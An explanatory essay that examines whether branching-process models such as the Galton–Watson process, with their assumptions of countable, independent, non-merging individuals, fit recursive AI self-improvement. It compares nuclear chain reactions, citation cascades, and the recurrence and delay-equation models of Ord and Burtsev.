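# Does recursive self-improvement have the population structure that branching models assume?

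## What a branching process assumes and why the assumptions matter

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, with or without humans involved. Writers use the term differently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in July 2026 that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to later models, while others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs with no people at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for all of these and also for cases where the gains soon fade, which has the advantage of not settling by definition whether the process runs away. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that "self" is only structural, meaning that the process feeds back on itself, whatever separate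 systems it contains.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of terms, traces the idea to before it had that name. It begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this process to a chain reaction in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and asked how many further improvements an average improvement sets off.

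The arithmetic of chain reactions comes from branching processes, which are random models of a population whose members reproduce independently of one another. Anyone who applies this arithmetic to AI research assumes that the research contains such a population. That assumption is not obviously true, and several conclusions about an intelligence explosion depend on it.

### The simplest branching process

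Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, wanted to know whether prominent English families were dying out because comfort had made them less fertile. To judge that, he needed to know how many families would die out by chance alone. He imagined a population in which each man has a random number of sons, but he could not solve the problem and turned to Henry William Watson, a clergyman and mathematician. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) recounts this history and describes the model, now called the Galton–Watson process.

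Suppose that a generation has n members, and that they leave X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ offspring. Then

size of the next generation = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

where the X's are independent of one another and all follow the same probability distribution. If n is zero, the sum is empty, and so is every generation after it. The average value of X is the offspring mean, m. One founder has on average m multiplied by itself t times as many descendants in generation t, so that an offspring mean of 1.1 gives about 117 descendants in the fiftieth generation and an offspring mean of 0.9 gives about 0.005. The threshold between growth and decline lies at m = 1.

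That one line of algebra contains five assumptions about the population.

1. Individuals are countable. There is a whole number of them, and it is clear when a new one has appeared.
2. One offspring distribution holds for everybody. A descendant in the hundredth generation has the same chances of leaving no offspring, one, two and so on as the founder had.
3. Individuals reproduce independently. The number of offspring that one of them leaves has no bearing on the number that any other leaves, which rules out competition, mutual help and common bad luck.
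4. Offspring coexist and add to the population. If an individual leaves two offspring, the next generation is larger by two, and both can reproduce. Neither replaces the other.
5. Each individual has one parent. The family tree forks and its branches never rejoin.

In *Extinction of Families*, Watson and Galton assumed that the chances of having a given number of sons were the same in every generation, and that all of a man's sons were born at one time. They conceded that "it cannot be asserted that these assumptions are correct", but argued that the chances probably change too slowly to spoil the general conclusions. The mathematics does not require separate generations, since some versions of the model let individuals reproduce at random times. Independence is more fundamental to the model. In *The Theory of Branching Processes* (1963), Theodore Harris described the rule that individuals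 "must not interfere with one another" as the assumption that unifies the whole theory. He thought it justified for some physical particles, but only in very restricted circumstances for living populations.

Dropping the assumption that individuals reproduce independently changes how the population grows in the long run. If individuals compete for food, each one makes life slightly harder for the rest. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, trace the standard equation for this to Thomas Malthus's essay on population. The equation subtracts from the population's growth a term proportional to the square of its size, because the number of competing pairs grows that way. A population that starts small still grows almost exponentially at first, but then it levels off at a fixed size. A Galton–Watson process above the threshold never levels off, and either dies out or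 grows without limit.

### Why neutrons fit

Neutrons in a reactor come closer to meeting the five assumptions than almost anything else. A neutron flies through the core until it escapes or hits a nucleus. The nucleus may deflect or capture it, or it may split, and then a random number of new neutrons replaces the original. Neutrons are countable. The two or three that a fission releases fly off separately, and each can cause another fission, so offspring coexist and add up. Each has one parent, the neutron that struck the nucleus. Neutrons behave independently because they are so sparse in matter that they practically never collide with one another (Dumonteil, Horton and colleagues, 2024, *Limit theorems for the neutron transport equation*). The offspring mean is what reactor physicists call k, the ratio between the numbers of neutrons in successive fission generations. David Hawkins and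 Stanislaw Ulam worked out much of this mathematics at Los Alamos in 1944, apparently without knowing of Galton and Watson's earlier work.

Even so, neutrons fit the model only roughly, because they don't all share a single offspring distribution. A neutron near the edge of the core is more likely to escape than one in the middle, and its energy affects what happens when it hits something. Dumonteil and colleagues therefore track every neutron's position, direction and energy, and their k describes the growth of the population as a whole. Some neutrons also appear late, after a fragment of the split nucleus has decayed. *Neutron fluctuations* (2015) handles this by treating the fragments that later emit neutrons as a second kind of individual. Another departure from the model matters for the comparison with AI. Some nuclei split spontaneously, at a rate that, as *Patchy nuclear chain reactions*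 (2020) notes, does not depend on how many neutrons are present. A reactor that has run out of neutrons can therefore start again, which a pure branching process cannot do once it reaches zero.

The randomness in a branching process also occurs in real physical systems. *The Chain-Length Distribution in Subcritical Systems* (Nolen, 2000) describes Godiva, a bare metal assembly at Los Alamos with a weak internal source of about 100 neutrons a second. When Godiva runs slightly below the threshold, with each neutron producing an average of 0.993 immediate offspring, fission chains start and die out so quickly that the assembly contains no neutrons more than 99.997% of the time.

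### The chance of dying out

Being above the threshold is no guarantee of survival, and the model gives the exact risk. Write p₀ for the probability that an individual leaves no offspring, p₁ for the probability that it leaves one, and so on, and let q be the probability that a single founder's line eventually dies out. The line dies out if the founder leaves no offspring, or leaves one whose own line dies out, or leaves two whose lines both die out, and so on through all possible numbers. *Extinction in a branching process* (2012) adds these cases up:

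q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

This sum depends on several of the five assumptions. The same q can appear on both sides only because an offspring faces the same chances as its parent did. Squaring q in p₂q² is valid only because the two lines fail independently and never merge.

The right-hand side is a generating function. A generating function represents a whole probability distribution as one formula, f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + …, with the probabilities as coefficients. The value of f at s = 0 is p₀, and its slope at s = 1 is the offspring mean. In this notation, the equation for dying out is q = f(q).

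Since the offspring probabilities add up to one, q = 1 is always a solution of q = f(q), and Watson wrongly concluded from this that every family eventually dies out. The probability of extinction is actually the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The probability that the line has died out by the first generation is f(0), by the second f(f(0)), and so on. These probabilities start low and rise, so they converge to the first solution they reach, which is the smallest. When m is 1 or less, that solution is 1 and the line is certain to die out, unless every individual leaves exactly one offspring. When m is greater than 1, there is a smaller solution, and the line has some chance of lasting forever.

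If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.1, the generating function is f(s) = e^(1.1(s − 1)). The Poisson distribution is the usual choice for counting events that have many independent opportunities to happen and a small chance at each. A third of founders leave no offspring. Of the lines descended from a single founder, 48% have died out by the second generation, 75% by the tenth, and about 82% in the long run, even though the population grows by 10% per generation on average. The average grows because the lines that last become large. A founder has an expected 117 descendants in the fiftieth generation, and nearly all of them belong to the minority of lines that last, which by then average about 660 members each.

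Extinction quickly becomes less likely as the number of founders grows. *Probabilistic proof for non-survival at criticality* (2022) proves that a process with n founders is the sum of n independent processes with one founder each, so all the lines die out with probability qⁿ. That is about 0.14 for ten founders and about 4 in a billion for a hundred. Bovier and Kraut show that with very many founders the population follows its average growth almost exactly. The first reactor ran at a multiplication factor of 1.0006. With Poisson offspring, a single founder's line would survive at that value only about once in 830 times, but the reactor's output rose smoothly because it held an enormous number of neutrons.

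The mean number of offspring, m, sets the threshold, but the risk of extinction above it also depends on how the number of offspring is distributed. If m stays at 1.1 but each individual has exactly two attempts at reproduction, each with a 55% chance of success, the probability of dying out falls from 0.82 to 0.67. If every individual instead leaves one offspring for certain and has a 10% chance of leaving a second, the mean is still 1.1, but the line never dies out. For processes just above the threshold, Corral and Font-Clos derive a survival probability of about 2(m − 1) divided by the variance of the number of offspring. Even an accurate estimate of m is therefore not enough to determine how likely a process is to die out.

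### What hangs on the question for AI

Where the threshold lies depends on what counts as an individual. If the individuals are improvements, runaway growth begins when each improvement leads, on average, to more than one other. If they are versions of a model, and each version has exactly one successor, then the mean number of offspring, m, is 1 by construction, regardless of how fast progress is. Bovier and Kraut exclude this case from their theory as trivial because it involves no branching. A threshold for such a line of versions has to be based on the size of the gains from one version to the next, not the number of offspring.

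A process above its threshold may also die out because of a bottleneck or bad luck. METR discusses accelerations that peter out when data, computing power or experiments become bottlenecks, which in a branching process would push m below 1. In the Galton–Watson model, bad luck can also end a line while m stays at 1.1 throughout. If luck ended an acceleration, a second attempt has the same chances as the first, but if a bottleneck did, a second attempt will probably run into the same bottleneck. A model that computes each step from the last with no random element cannot represent stalls caused by luck. A stall need not be final as long as human researchers go on finding improvements by themselves, because those improvements can restart the process, as spontaneous fissions restart a reactor.

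The number of starting points also matters. In the Poisson example, going from one founder to ten raises the chance that some line survives from 18% to 86%. If laboratories, or copies of an AI system, were founders in this sense, ten would be far more likely than one to set off lasting growth, even if none had become better at research. The calculation assumes that the ten succeed or fail independently, so a shock that hit them all would undo much of the advantage. If self-improvement is not a population process, the number of starting points may matter for other reasons or hardly at all.

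There are four competing descriptions of recursive self-improvement. The first, and the closest to the chain reaction, treats improvements as individuals that reproduce, each setting off a random number of further improvements. The second follows a single line of versions, in which one AI system builds the next. It replaces the population with a recurrence, a rule that computes the next level of capability from the present one. The third comes from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which describes a network of coupled laboratories with a reproduction matrix, a table of how strongly an improvement at each laboratory raises later improvement at itself and every other. The fourth treats self-improvement as a search under a compute budget, which tries many variants and gives more resources to those that score well. This view suits systems such as the Darwin Gödel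 Machine, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes as an AI agent that tests changes to itself and keeps an archive of diverse agents from which several lines of development can continue.

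## The case for treating improvements as individuals that reproduce

Recursive self-improvement most closely resembles a chain reaction when we treat improvements as the individuals. An improvement here is any idea that makes an AI system better when a person or the system itself implements it, such as a cleaner set of training data or faster code. It is the offspring of an earlier improvement if the earlier one led to its discovery. The improvements correspond to the neutrons, and the AI system to the reactor core.

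On this view, it doesn't matter whether there are many AI systems or only one. A single system can contain thousands of improvements, which may be enough for luck to average out, and the population of improvements can grow without any system copying itself.

### From Turing's minds to Fermi's pile

Alan Turing (1950) compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether machines can think. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If she was right, an idea put into a machine would have a brief effect and then fade, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size also causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought most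 human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

In Turing's comparison the ideas are the individuals, and their mean number of offspring, m, depends on the mind that receives them. A subcritical mind, with m below 1, can still be productive, because each idea from outside leads on average to 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) ideas, counting itself, or two ideas if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. Turing described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as proof.

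Yudkowsky's version, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, is based on the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each of the early steps, but after the last it doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The pile had reached a k of 1.0006. At 0.9994, each neutron from an outside source would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total, and then the chain would have ended. A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold after a change that looks just as small.

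Yudkowsky also conceded that the comparison with fission is inexact. A programmer cannot keep applying the same software improvement to the same line of code, and has to invent a new one each time. Discoveries differ so much that economists have no common unit for counting how many it takes to produce the next. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished cycles, in which the same transformation repeats, as in fission, from cascades, in which one thing leads to a different thing, as farming led to writing. Human insights, he wrote, have often cascaded but "don't quite cycle". His question about an AI's average multiplication factor makes sense if improvements trigger further improvements so regularly that an observer can ignore the differences between them.

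*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with the same reactor, though Yudkowsky states in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. He uses k for a return on investment, meaning how much ability an AI gains from the thinking it spends on improving itself. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests a million units of work would get back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add about 0.00001 more. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he thinks it has been for the world economy. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

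The growth rate in Fermi's pile depended on how quickly the neutrons appeared. About 0.6% of them appeared late, and without these k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had appeared at once and k had still been 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Returns on investment are easier to defend than counts of improvements, because they don't require a common unit for discoveries. But a return doesn't describe a population of individuals. It can be above or below 1, but it doesn't measure how likely bad luck is to end the process. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could predict the threshold for AI as Fermi had for a nuclear chain reaction, because Fermi understood uranium atoms far better than anyone understands the range of possible thinking programs. Using the mathematics of extinction requires counting individual improvements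 and accounting for how they differ from neutrons.

### Improvements are not alike

A branching process can have several types of individual, each with its own offspring distribution. The variety among improvements, from a new training method to a corrected line of code, therefore doesn't rule out a branching model, even though neutrons are much more alike. Reactor physicists already treat the fission fragments that emit delayed neutrons as a separate type.

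Suppose there are two types of improvement, insights and tweaks. On average, an insight leads to 0.2 further insights and 3 tweaks, and a tweak leads to 0.2 insights and 0.5 tweaks. Each type produces fewer than one of its own kind on average, and a tweak has fewer than one offspring in total. The population still grows, settling into a mixture of nearly five tweaks to each insight and then increasing by about 14% per generation. The growth factor, 1.14, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages, and it takes the place of m in the one-type model.

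The method requires types to recur. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows what happens when they do not. (He is a neuroscientist, not the Theodore Harris who wrote the 1963 book on branching processes.) He begins with a standard model of biological evolution, which has a fixed list of genotypes. In that model, the proportions of genotypes stabilize, and the largest eigenvalue sets the growth rate. AI programs that design their successors have no such list. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so a lineage practically never returns to a program it has already produced. Harris therefore replaces the list with an infinite tree on which no type appears twice.

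Long-run success then depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allot to its offspring, and the lineage exponent is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. The mean is geometric because growth compounds. If average fitness alternated between 1.5 and 0.6, its ordinary average would be 1.05, yet the lineage would shrink by 10% every two generations. Harris proves that, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and may even fall towards zero.

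His individuals are whole programs, but they raise the same difficulty that Yudkowsky conceded for improvements. If each improvement is truly new, nobody can estimate its offspring distribution from earlier ones. Sorting improvements into types makes the model usable only if they fall into broad classes whose average number of offspring stays steady. That might be true for a few generations, then stop being true as the easy improvements in each class run out.

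### What counts as one improvement

Unlike a neutron, an improvement has no physically defined unit. A laboratory might record a new training method as a single improvement or as the ten code changes that make it up. If it also splits every later improvement into ten, it counts ten times as many parents and ten times as many offspring, so m stays the same.

The calculated risk of dying out depends on how improvements are counted. In the earlier example with Poisson offspring and an m of 1.1, a single founder's line has a 0.82 chance of dying out. If the same founder is recorded as ten small changes, it becomes ten founders. If each of them has the same offspring distribution as before, the chance that all ten lines die out is only 0.14, even though the process itself hasn't changed.

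The mistake is to assume that the small changes have the same offspring distribution as the large ones. Small changes arrive in batches of ten, because each later training method also consists of ten changes. Suppose instead that each small change leads to a Poisson number of batches with a mean of 0.11. Its average number of offspring is still 1.1, but the variance is ten times larger, and the chance that all ten lines die out is again exactly 0.82. A modeller can therefore choose any unit, as long as they remeasure the whole offspring distribution in that unit.

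This answers the objection in principle, but nobody has measured how widely the number of offspring varies among improvements to AI. Even m can be estimated reliably only if engineers record improvements at the same level of detail throughout. If they logged this year's training method as one improvement and next year's as ten, m would appear to jump tenfold.

### Using an idea does not use it up

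Fission uses up the neutron that causes it, but an idea can be used again. People have used Newton's calculus, one of Yudkowsky's examples of an insight, to solve new problems for more than three centuries.

A modeller could allow for this by counting each surviving idea as one of its own offspring, but the threshold would then no longer mean anything. Every idea would leave at least one descendant, so the chance of dying out would be zero, m could never fall below 1, and a field that produced one new idea a century would count as supercritical.

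It is better to count only the new improvements that a parent leads to over its whole useful life. An improvement that leads to a new one every two years on average has an m of 1.5 if it stays useful for three years and 0.5 if it stays useful for one. This is still a branching process, since branching models allow parents and offspring to overlap.

Two difficulties remain. Several laboratories can use the same idea at once, so an improvement may have offspring at each of them, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much developers would share. Ideas that last can also combine. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so if new improvements come from pairs, their number grows roughly with the square of the population. Each idea then has more offspring as the population grows, whereas Malthus's competition for food leaves each individual with fewer. Both violate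 the model's assumption that the number of offspring an individual has does not depend on which others exist. An improvement that comes from a pair also has two parents, but the model allows only one.

### Measuring how ideas spread and lead to others

Several groups have fitted models of reproduction to the history of science, though none was studying AI. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) applied epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings of particle interactions that help physicists organize long calculations. They went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, counting the authors who used or discussed the diagrams in the years after they reached each country. The individuals are physicists, and a physicist's offspring are the colleagues who pick up the diagrams from that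 physicist.

In the simplest model, the best fit implied that each user would produce about 12 new users in the United States, 50 in Japan and 6 in the Soviet Union if no one else had yet learned the method. When the team added a period of learning before first use, the figures rose to 38, 150 and 53. The Soviet estimate grew about ninefold with no change in the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. All the estimates are high, however, and Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the many years over which a physicist could pass the method on, rather than to unusually fast adoption. Such a long period is what one would expect for something that is not used up when people use it.

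The study's equations track averages and leave out chance, so they cannot be used to test whether the individuals acted independently. The historical record suggests that they did not. Nearly every adopter had repeated contact with other users before publishing with the diagrams, so many adopters had several "parents". The start of the Cold War also cut Soviet physicists off from American ones just before the diagrams appeared, so a single event hindered adoption across a whole country. Finally, the study measures how one idea is copied, which does not show whether that idea leads to new ones.

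Citations fit the argument better, because a paper usually adds something to the work it cites. *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* (2020) contrasts them with social media cascades, which often pass on a short message, whereas knowledge tends to change and develop as one paper builds on another.

*A mathematical theory of citing*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, explicitly treats citations as a branching process. In the model, scientists cite some papers from the previous year and copy the rest of their references from those papers' lists. A paper's citations in its first year are its children, and the copies made from them a year later are its grandchildren. If a tenth of all references go to new papers, each citation leads on average to 0.9 citations the following year, which is below the critical threshold of one. The 0.9 follows directly from that tenth and from the assumption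 that the same number of papers is published every year. The model also describes the reproduction of entries in reference lists, which people can copy without reading the paper. For both reasons, the result is not evidence that ideas in general are subcritical.

The model predicts that papers with many more than 200 citations should be very rare, but the actual distribution runs smoothly into the thousands. Simkin and Roychowdhury fix this by letting papers differ in how likely scientists are to cite them. The most citable papers then have an offspring mean of about 0.998, and the predicted limit rises to about 300,000 citations. This branching model therefore matches the data only if individuals differ, even though such differences looked like an objection to branching models.

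The best test of independence is Golosovsky and Solomon's (2012) *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process*, which traced the citations of 40,195 physics papers published in 1984. If each citation attracted others independently and at the same rate, a paper with ten times as many citations as another of the same age would gain new ones ten times as fast. It gained them faster than that, and the difference grew as the papers aged. By the end, the relation was a power law with an exponent of about 1.25, so a paper with ten times the citations gained about eighteen times as many new ones.

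Earlier studies had mostly found exponents close to 1, which would fit independence. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, traced the disagreement to a method of adding up the data that is unreliable when counts are small and erratic. That method also gave an exponent near 1 for the physics papers they had studied, but its results failed a consistency check that their own method's results passed. They also cite a study of American patents, which are closer to technical improvements than physics papers are. Four methods in that study gave exponents between 1.12 and 1.38.

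An exponent above 1 does not prove that citations reinforce one another, because better papers both have more citations and attract more, which alone could produce the pattern. Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, therefore examined the links between papers. Suppose that paper C cites paper B, which cites paper A. C may then cite A as well, and each paper citing A that C cites gives it another route to A. If the routes acted independently, two or three of them would make C roughly two or three times as likely to cite A as one would. The measured increases were about fourfold and ninefold. Part of this may reflect subject matter, since a paper that cites three successors of A is probably on A's topic, but the results do not fit the simple picture of separate branches.

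m therefore changes with the size of the population. In the 2014 model, the number of further citations that each citation brings about starts well below 1 and rises as citations accumulate. Beyond roughly 600 to 1,000 citations, papers' citation counts showed no sign of levelling off even after 25 years. An ordinary paper that collects many citations early can therefore cross the threshold by luck, which cannot happen in a Galton–Watson process because m is fixed.

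There is a stronger reason to expect such reinforcement in AI research. An improvement that makes an AI system better at research helps it find all later improvements, including unrelated ones. Turing compared ideas multiplying in a mind to neutrons multiplying in an atomic pile. Neutrons do not add uranium to the pile, and his comparison likewise kept the size of the mind fixed, but in self-improvement the ideas also make the mind larger.

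No published study appears to have fitted a Galton–Watson process to AI research. The nearest is Burtsev's model, which has a reproduction number, with a threshold at 1, that compares how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress becomes harder. But capability in this model is a continuous quantity that follows a deterministic equation, so there are no individuals to count and no randomness. Burtsev also chose the parameter values for illustration. To estimate an offspring distribution, someone would need a record of which improvements to AI led to which others, with improvements measured in a constant unit and those that led to nothing included.

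## The case for a single line of versions described by a recurrence

To say how good the latest AI system is, one can follow the system itself instead of counting improvements or recording which led to which. Each system helps build its successor, which replaces it and helps build the next one. There is always exactly one current version, so the population is always one. What changes is that version's level of capability, which can rise by 3% or fall by half.

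On this view, all running copies of the current version count as one entry in the sequence, just as all printed copies of a textbook edition count as one edition. Each successor replaces its parent, whereas the Galton–Watson model assumes that offspring coexist and add to the population. The model also assumes that individuals reproduce independently, which does not apply when there is only one individual at a time.

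### Good's successive machines

This description is as old as the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected machines cleverer than any person to design all later machines, so the first of them would be the last invention people need to make.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes the step that produces a sequence of machines. He supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one is more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each new machine. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

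This argument needs only one machine at each step. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for the things that can stop his sequence: disasters, a lack of inclination to continue, and deliberate prevention. A machine that can design a better one does so unless it meets a defeater, so luck also plays no part in the argument. In a Galton–Watson process, a family line can end without any defeater because its founder happens to leave no offspring.

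But the sequence alone does not guarantee an explosion. Levels can rise at every step without passing a fixed ceiling, as the series 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on stays below 2. The outcome depends on how much each machine adds and how long it takes.

### Ord's equations

Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback, in which capability, A, grows continuously:

dA/dt = kA^r

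The constant k sets the speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability affects further growth. If r is 0, capability grows linearly. If r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. For example, when r is 2 and both k and the starting level are 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and has no finite value at time 1. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field literally expects this. The hope is that the curve fits a substantial part of the real trajectory before it stops applying.

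Some economists derive r by taking A to be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. The amount of AI research labour is then A multiplied by the available computing power. Researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find, at a rate given by β. With computing power held fixed, r is 1 + λ − β, and a singularity requires λ to be greater than β. The model represents AI workers only as a total quantity of labour, so no worker has offspring and the workforce cannot die out by chance.

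Ord's complaint about the differential equation is that it lets every gain feed back at once. In reality, a laboratory has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute anything. He therefore moves to a recurrence:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is the capability after n trips around the improvement loop, and f(A) is the amount that a system at level A adds in one trip. If f(A) = A² and the starting level is 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in the time of one trip, when the recurrence has reached only 2.

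If every trip takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity. By any given date the line has completed a finite number of trips, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same is true if the trips vary in length but never take less than some positive minimum, however short.

Ord then lets the generation time vary, writing T(n) for the duration of the nth trip. His theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

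- The durations T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … have a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from all the trips add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Solomonoff's "speed explosion" of 1985, which Chalmers also discusses, meets both. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

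Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on. About 12,000 trips fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit. Ord points out that there is no singularity in this case even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the times are changed slightly, so that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many trips fit into about 101 years. Adding only 1/n to A on the nth trip is then enough for a singularity. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the trips shorten.

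Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but such a quick loop changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and would probably soon run out of gains. If the generation time settles at some minimum while each generation adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds plausible. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generations, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off near some ceiling.

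Levels of capability, like improvements, depend on the scale used to measure them. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress in chess programs is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning. Whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore depends on the scale chosen. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But it can still disappear on some scales. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes may go to infinity while its accuracy only reaches 100%.

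### A generation time without generations

Ord borrowed the term "generation time" from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time a person, infection or fission takes to produce new ones. He applies it to AI but concedes that some improvement loops will have no clear generations of AI systems.

The borrowing does not affect his theorem, which uses only the durations of the trips, but it carries over nothing else from population models. A population's generation time is an average over many parents and, together with the mean number of offspring, determines growth. The recurrence replaces the number of offspring with the function f, which gives the size of a gain.

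Ord also describes a continuous version, in which the growth of capability at time t depends on capability at time t − T, because gains take time T to improve research. With a fixed delay, this equation cannot produce a singularity either.

### A reproduction number for a single line

Burtsev derives his reproduction number from a delayed equation of this kind. He measures capability, x, as the average logarithm of the cost reduction across a fixed set of research tasks. The rate of progress is the product of a baseline rate of research, the ease of further progress at the present level of capability, and the boost from AI assistance. The boost depends on capability τ years ago, where τ is the time an improvement takes to raise research productivity.

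The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

- The recursive gain, a, is the proportional increase in later research productivity per unit of added capability, if nothing gets in the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the successor.
- The frontier hardening, σ, is the proportional loss of productivity per unit of added capability as the remaining problems become harder.

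Suppose a is 6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the starting values in one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios. Raising x by 0.01 would increase later research productivity by about 6%, but only half of this increase takes effect. Harder problems reduce productivity by about 2%. The 3% gain is 1.5 times the 2% loss, so R is 1.5.

To see what R does over time, Burtsev follows a small lead, ξ, which is the amount by which capability is ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If v is the current speed of progress, then

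dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a system that is ahead faces harder problems. The second increases it, because the lead from τ years ago now improves research. The lead grows if χa is greater than σ, that is, if R is greater than 1, and shrinks if R is less than 1. Since v multiplies both terms, a laboratory that spends more on research moves faster, but the threshold stays the same.

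The lead settles into growth at some steady rate, γ. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by vσ gives 1 + γ/(vσ) = R e^(−γτ). When research is very fast, the fraction on the left becomes negligible, and the growth rate approaches

γ = ln R/τ

If R is 1.5 and τ is half a year, the limit is about 0.81 a year, which means the lead multiplies by 1.5 every six months, or by 2.25 every year. More research cannot push the rate beyond this limit unless the cycle gets shorter, and slow research can leave the rate far below it. At the initial speed in Burtsev's scenarios, capability would take 24 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling without feedback. At that speed, the same R makes a lead grow by only about 4% a year, so a system above the threshold could appear to make ordinary progress for years.

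Burtsev's model has no individuals. It tracks a lead, which can have any size. A lead of 0.01 becomes 0.015, with no chance variation in how many successors it leaves. R is therefore not an average number of offspring, although it resembles one because a population with offspring mean m and a fixed generation time τ grows at exactly ln m/τ. The equation q = f(q) for the risk of dying out does not apply to this model.

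The models also differ below the threshold, since a population with m below 1 dies out, while with R below 1 a lead fades but capability keeps rising. In one scenario R never reaches 1, yet AI assistance still shortens the time to get halfway to the capability ceiling, where Burtsev places human-level AI, from 24 years to about 21. It shortens the time to reach 80% of the ceiling, where he places superintelligence, from 96 years to 74. These figures are illustrative, and the difference between the models does not depend on them.

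Nor does R have to stay where it is. In the scenario that starts at 1.5, it climbs to about 2.1 as more of the gains get through, and drops below 1 when capability is about two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The amplification ends there, and what it has already added remains. (Burtsev also extends the model to several coupled laboratories, but none of this depends on having more than one.)

### Adding chance

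Ord and Burtsev omit luck from their main equations, yet some revisions make a system worse. The simplest way to include luck is to multiply capability by a random factor at each revision. Capability after a hundred revisions is then the starting capability times a hundred random factors.

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the factors are independent and follow the same distribution, the sum of their logarithms over many revisions will be close to the mean logarithm times the number of revisions. So capability typically grows if that mean is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Kenneth Harris's lineage exponent, described above, involves the same kind of average, since a geometric mean is calculated by averaging logarithms and converting back.

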